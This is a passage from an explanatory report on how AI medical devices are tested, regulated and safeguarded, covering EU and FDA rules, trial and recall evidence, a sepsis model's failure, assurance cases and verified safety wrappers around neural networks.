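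The same guidance recommends cryptographic checks on data, which include the hashing defence against altered images. The scanner needs a secret key for this defence, because an intruder who alters an X-ray can also replace a plain hash stored beside it. The scanner computes a code from the image and the key, and the software that runs the network checks this code before accepting the image. Without the key, an intruder has practically no chance of producing a valid code for an altered image. The check has to come before any resizing or compression, because those steps also change pixels.

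### Europe and the ISO standard

The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers must state the accuracy in the instructions and make the system resilient to errors and faults. Where appropriate, they must take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data.

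European law will require manufacturers to deal with adversarial examples, but Article 15 doesn't specify an ε, an attack or a pass mark, and it doesn't mention proof. Nor does it explicitly require adversarial testing, although another article of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document it. In practice, a manufacturer would struggle to show that its measures work without attacking its own network.

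These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, manufacturers follow the EU's ordinary device regulations.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the only one of these texts that deals directly with formal proof. It describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. It also lets the developer choose the perturbation set, so a manufacturer could follow the standard and still certify robustness over a set that includes the original scan with its lesion erased.

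### A discussion paper on generative devices

The rules so far assume that a device has a fixed kind of output. Generative devices produce free text or images, and they may give different answers to the same question. On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper about them, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the agency's web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not propose policy changes, and does not settle whether its ideas fall within the FDA's legal powers.

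The FDA says its usual approach, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may not work for generative AI devices because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) summarises this as the impracticality of testing every conceivable input.

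Testers can bound a failure rate without trying every possible input, which is impossible for an X-ray classifier too. If about 3,000 randomly chosen real conversations contained no dangerous answer, testers could rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, however many other conversations were possible. The obstacles seem to be that nobody has a random sample of real conversations before the device is in use, and that a qualified person has to judge every free-text answer.

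The FDA's alternative is modeled on how hospitals assess doctors, who pass exams and then work under supervision rather than being tested on every possible patient. A manufacturer would first run benchmarks on the finished device, not just on the general-purpose model inside it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the ten proposed elements. One covers prompt injection, other hostile prompts, and conversations that drift outside the device's purpose. Another checks whether answers stay consistent when questions are repeated or reworded. If the FDA adopted these elements, it would ask for attack tests and stress tests on generative devices, but the list does not include formal proof.

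The second stage is clinical confirmation, which can take five forms:

- running the device on stored patient data
- running it alongside real care while hiding its answers from the staff ("shadow deployment")
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers on real cases
- a prospective study, which follows new patients as they arrive

How much of this a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A device that advises on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit would need more than one that advises on hydrocortisone for poison ivy, even though both only provide information.

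Exam results are weaker evidence of ability for models than for doctors. An exam tests a small part of medicine, and hospitals trust the result because people who can answer its questions can usually do related things it didn't test. The same can't be assumed of models, since some can answer questions about medical images without seeing the images. Benchmarks for generative devices would need controls that detect this.

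Lawyers and consultants found other gaps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, points out that the FDA does not specify how much testing each level of risk would require. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the more basic problem that a manufacturer is supposed to derive its pass marks from the device's design requirements, but the discussion paper doesn't explain how to write those requirements for a generative device. This is again the specification problem, which a set of benchmarks doesn't solve.

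### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance and would gain from faster approvals, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, whereas monitoring continues for as long as people use the device and can catch failures that nobody predicted. The stress-test evidence supports the point about monitoring, since Zech and colleagues found only by accident that black and white were reversed in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays.

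However, monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached patients, and often slowly. Suppose a device gives a dangerous answer to 1 patient in 1,000, handles 10,000 patients a month, and has clinicians review 200 random answers a month. On average, the reviewers will see one dangerous answer every five months, and about 50 patients will receive one in that time. A larger review would find the problem sooner but would also remove part of the saving that makes the trade attractive. The trade looks more reasonable for a device that drafts reports for a radiologist to correct than for one that acts alone.

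Lenz also doubts that the FDA will go through with it. An earlier FDA guidance document allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice by the time RAPS published *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two-part risk scale but wants the FDA to refine it. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools or drive investment away. The American Medical Association (AMA) also wants oversight to depend on risk, and wants it to protect patients while supporting innovation.

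An earlier FDA request for comment, on how to monitor AI devices in use, drew more than 100 responses, which were more clearly divided. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. If companies got both lighter premarket studies and no new monitoring duties, the FDA would have less evidence both before and after sale.

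Commentators disagree on whether the FDA could adopt the plan under current law. Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit existing processes and only the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says new legislation is almost certainly necessary.

According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, Senator Bill Cassidy has released a discussion draft of a bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. Comments are open until 1 December 2026. The FDA's digital health director told the news site STAT that the agency's next step is formal guidance, but Covington warns that this could take months or years. After a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance documents took several years.

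Companies are already building generative AI devices for chest X-rays. In 2026 the FDA gave two products that draft radiology reports "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### The evidence behind cleared devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

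| Stage | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial's main measure was a patient outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes here are results such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit. Radiology had 1,059 devices but only three trials.

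These figures are probably too low. The researchers found most trials by following links in the FDA's summaries of each device, and some summaries were unavailable. They could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance or that the summary doesn't mention. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found that the FDA's summaries described prospective data for 53 of 691 devices (7.7%), which is more devices than Abulibdeh and colleagues found in a list almost twice as long. The abstract by Abulibdeh and colleagues describes all 34 trials as prospective, but their table lists four as retrospective.

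A device that hasn't been through a trial may still have been tested. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. Most such studies run the device on stored images and compare its answers with a reference, as the CheXNet study did. They support a claim about accuracy on a sample, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues were mainly looking for evidence that patients fare better.

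The samples are also small for claims about rare errors. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, fewer than half of the summaries gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. A test of that size with no errors rules out only error rates above about 1%. If half of the patients have the disease, it rules out only rates of missed cases above about 2%. Only 31 of the 691 summaries described the patients' demographics, so a hospital usually can't tell whether the sample resembled its own patients.

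Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that manufacturers run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, then a trial of at least 2,000 patients that measures outcomes. Two thousand patients are too few for many questions. If 5% of patients normally die, a trial with 1,000 patients in each of two groups would reliably detect only a fall to about 2.6%. Detecting a fall to 4%, which would still be a very good result for software, takes a trial of roughly 13,500 patients. The researchers acknowledge that the manufacturer may have replaced the version under test by the time such a trial ends.

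They also had no comparison group of devices without AI. Those devices can use the 510(k) route too, so the shortage of trials may be due more to how the US regulates devices than to AI.

### Recalls and a sepsis alarm

If testing before sale is limited, faults should appear in use. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, as summarised by the American Hospital Association, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a combined 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

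Most of the recalled products had no clinical validation, but this does not show that validation would have prevented the recalls, because a company that skips clinical studies may also write worse software. The 6.3% recall rate is also a poor guide to how often these devices are wrong. A recall happens only when somebody notices a fault, and a device's failure to detect pneumonia can go unnoticed because the X-ray looks ordinary and some patients get worse anyway.

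The best-documented failure in clinical use involved a sepsis model that the FDA had not cleared. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an evaluation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

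The study didn't measure harm, and doctors recognised many of those cases without an alert. But a hospital relying on the alarm would have had much less protection than it expected.

### Which tests could have caught these failures

Proving the sepsis model robust would have been easy and would have revealed no problem. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability. Because the sum is linear, a verifier could check each patient in well under a second without splitting the problem into cases. It would check only whether small measurement errors could switch an alert on or off, so a model that consistently gave no alert for a patient with sepsis would pass.

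A gradient attack would have done no better. On a linear model, the attack and the proof amount to the same calculation.

A shifted test with a fixed cut-off revealed the model's weaknesses. It used stored records, so any hospital with labelled cases could have run it before switching the alarm on. Another stress test could hide from the model everything recorded after a doctor first orders antibiotics, because an alarm is of little use once treatment has begun.

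The recalls are harder to match to a method, because "diagnostic or measurement errors" covers many faults. Ordinary software testing, including tests with damaged files and heavy loads, is the natural way to catch a device that loses its function or responds late. A proof could have caught a measurement error that breaks an exact rule, as it did for the glucose models in which more insulin raised predicted glucose. If a network misreads a type of patient that its developers never tested, a stress test on that type of patient has the best chance of revealing the error.

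None of the failures described here involved an attacker. On this evidence, a manufacturer with a limited budget should test performance on local data and patient subgroups before testing robustness to pixel-level changes. Generative devices that read text from outside the hospital are the exception, because injecting instructions into that text takes little skill.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

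An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, splits it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence and stated assumptions. The method is common in railways and nuclear power, and in 2014 the FDA recommended it for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's veins.

For software that moves suspected pneumonias up a radiologist's reading list, the main claim might be that using it is safer than reading X-rays in order of arrival. The supporting claims could include these.

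| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The network finds at least 90% of pneumonias | Test on labelled local X-rays with a fixed cut-off | Next year's patients resemble the sample |
| Ordinary exposure changes don't alter its answer | Proof or dense search over brightness on the test images | The brightness range matches the hospital's machines |
| Nobody has altered the image | Codes computed with a secret key, penetration test | The key stays secret |
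| A missed pneumonia waits at most an hour longer | Proof about the list software | A radiologist is on duty |

This layout of the argument shows which assumption to monitor. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, only the first two rows need new evidence.

Reviewers can also add up the doubts about the four claims. If each claim has at most a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4%, even if the errors are related. But someone has to supply the 1% figures, and only some of them come from measurement. The proof in the last row may be practically certain, but the claim in the first row depends on next year's patients, so more work on the proof would hardly change the total chance of error.

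An assurance case can also become a formality that fails to identify real hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. A manufacturer with a successful product could make the same mistake. The usual safeguard is an independent reviewer who looks for reasons why each claim might be false.

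### Proving the software around the network

The last row of the table needs no proof about the network. Engineers can put a small, ordinary program between the network and the patient and verify that program instead. The proof assumes the network may return anything, so the network's size doesn't matter.

A bad classifier can delay a sick patient by moving other patients' X-rays ahead on the reading list. To limit the delay, the program keeps a counter for each X-ray, starting at 0. It may move another X-ray ahead of it only if the counter is below 10, and it then adds 1. The counter therefore never exceeds 10, so if reading an X-ray takes at most six minutes, the classifier can delay a patient by at most an hour.

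Under this guarantee, an urgent X-ray may have to wait on a busy day behind others that have already been overtaken ten times.

An insulin pump can have a similar wrapper:

- if the latest glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, deliver nothing
- otherwise deliver the dose that the network suggests, but never more than a limit U

One of the glucose networks that Kushner and colleagues tested predicted a steep rise for a patient whose glucose was dangerously low. With this wrapper, the pump would have delivered no insulin. The proof has only two cases, and a programmer can check it by reading the code. But the proof covers the sensor reading, not the patient's actual glucose, so a sensor stuck at 150 would defeat the first rule. Repeated doses just below U could also add up to an overdose unless another rule limits the total over several hours.

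A wrapper can also reject an input image that is the wrong size, lacks a valid code, or has an average brightness outside the range the developer tested. It can't recognise every unfamiliar image, and the network's own confidence isn't a reliable way to catch the rest, as with the skin networks on conditions missing from their training.

When a check fails, or when the network's answer is too uncertain, the wrapper refers the case to a clinician. Conformal prediction is one way to set the uncertainty threshold. A proof can guarantee that the referral happens, but not that a clinician is free to look at the case or will read it correctly. The threshold also determines the workload. If a clinic sees 400 patients a day and the wrapper refers 15% of them, clinicians have to review 60 cases a day.

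Wrappers work best against harmful actions, such as an excessive dose or a long delay, because a program can block an action without knowing the diagnosis. But no simple rule will catch a missed disease if the network confidently clears an X-ray that looks ordinary in every way the wrapper can measure. In a device that works without a doctor, a wrapper can guarantee that the network causes no missed cases only by referring every patient.
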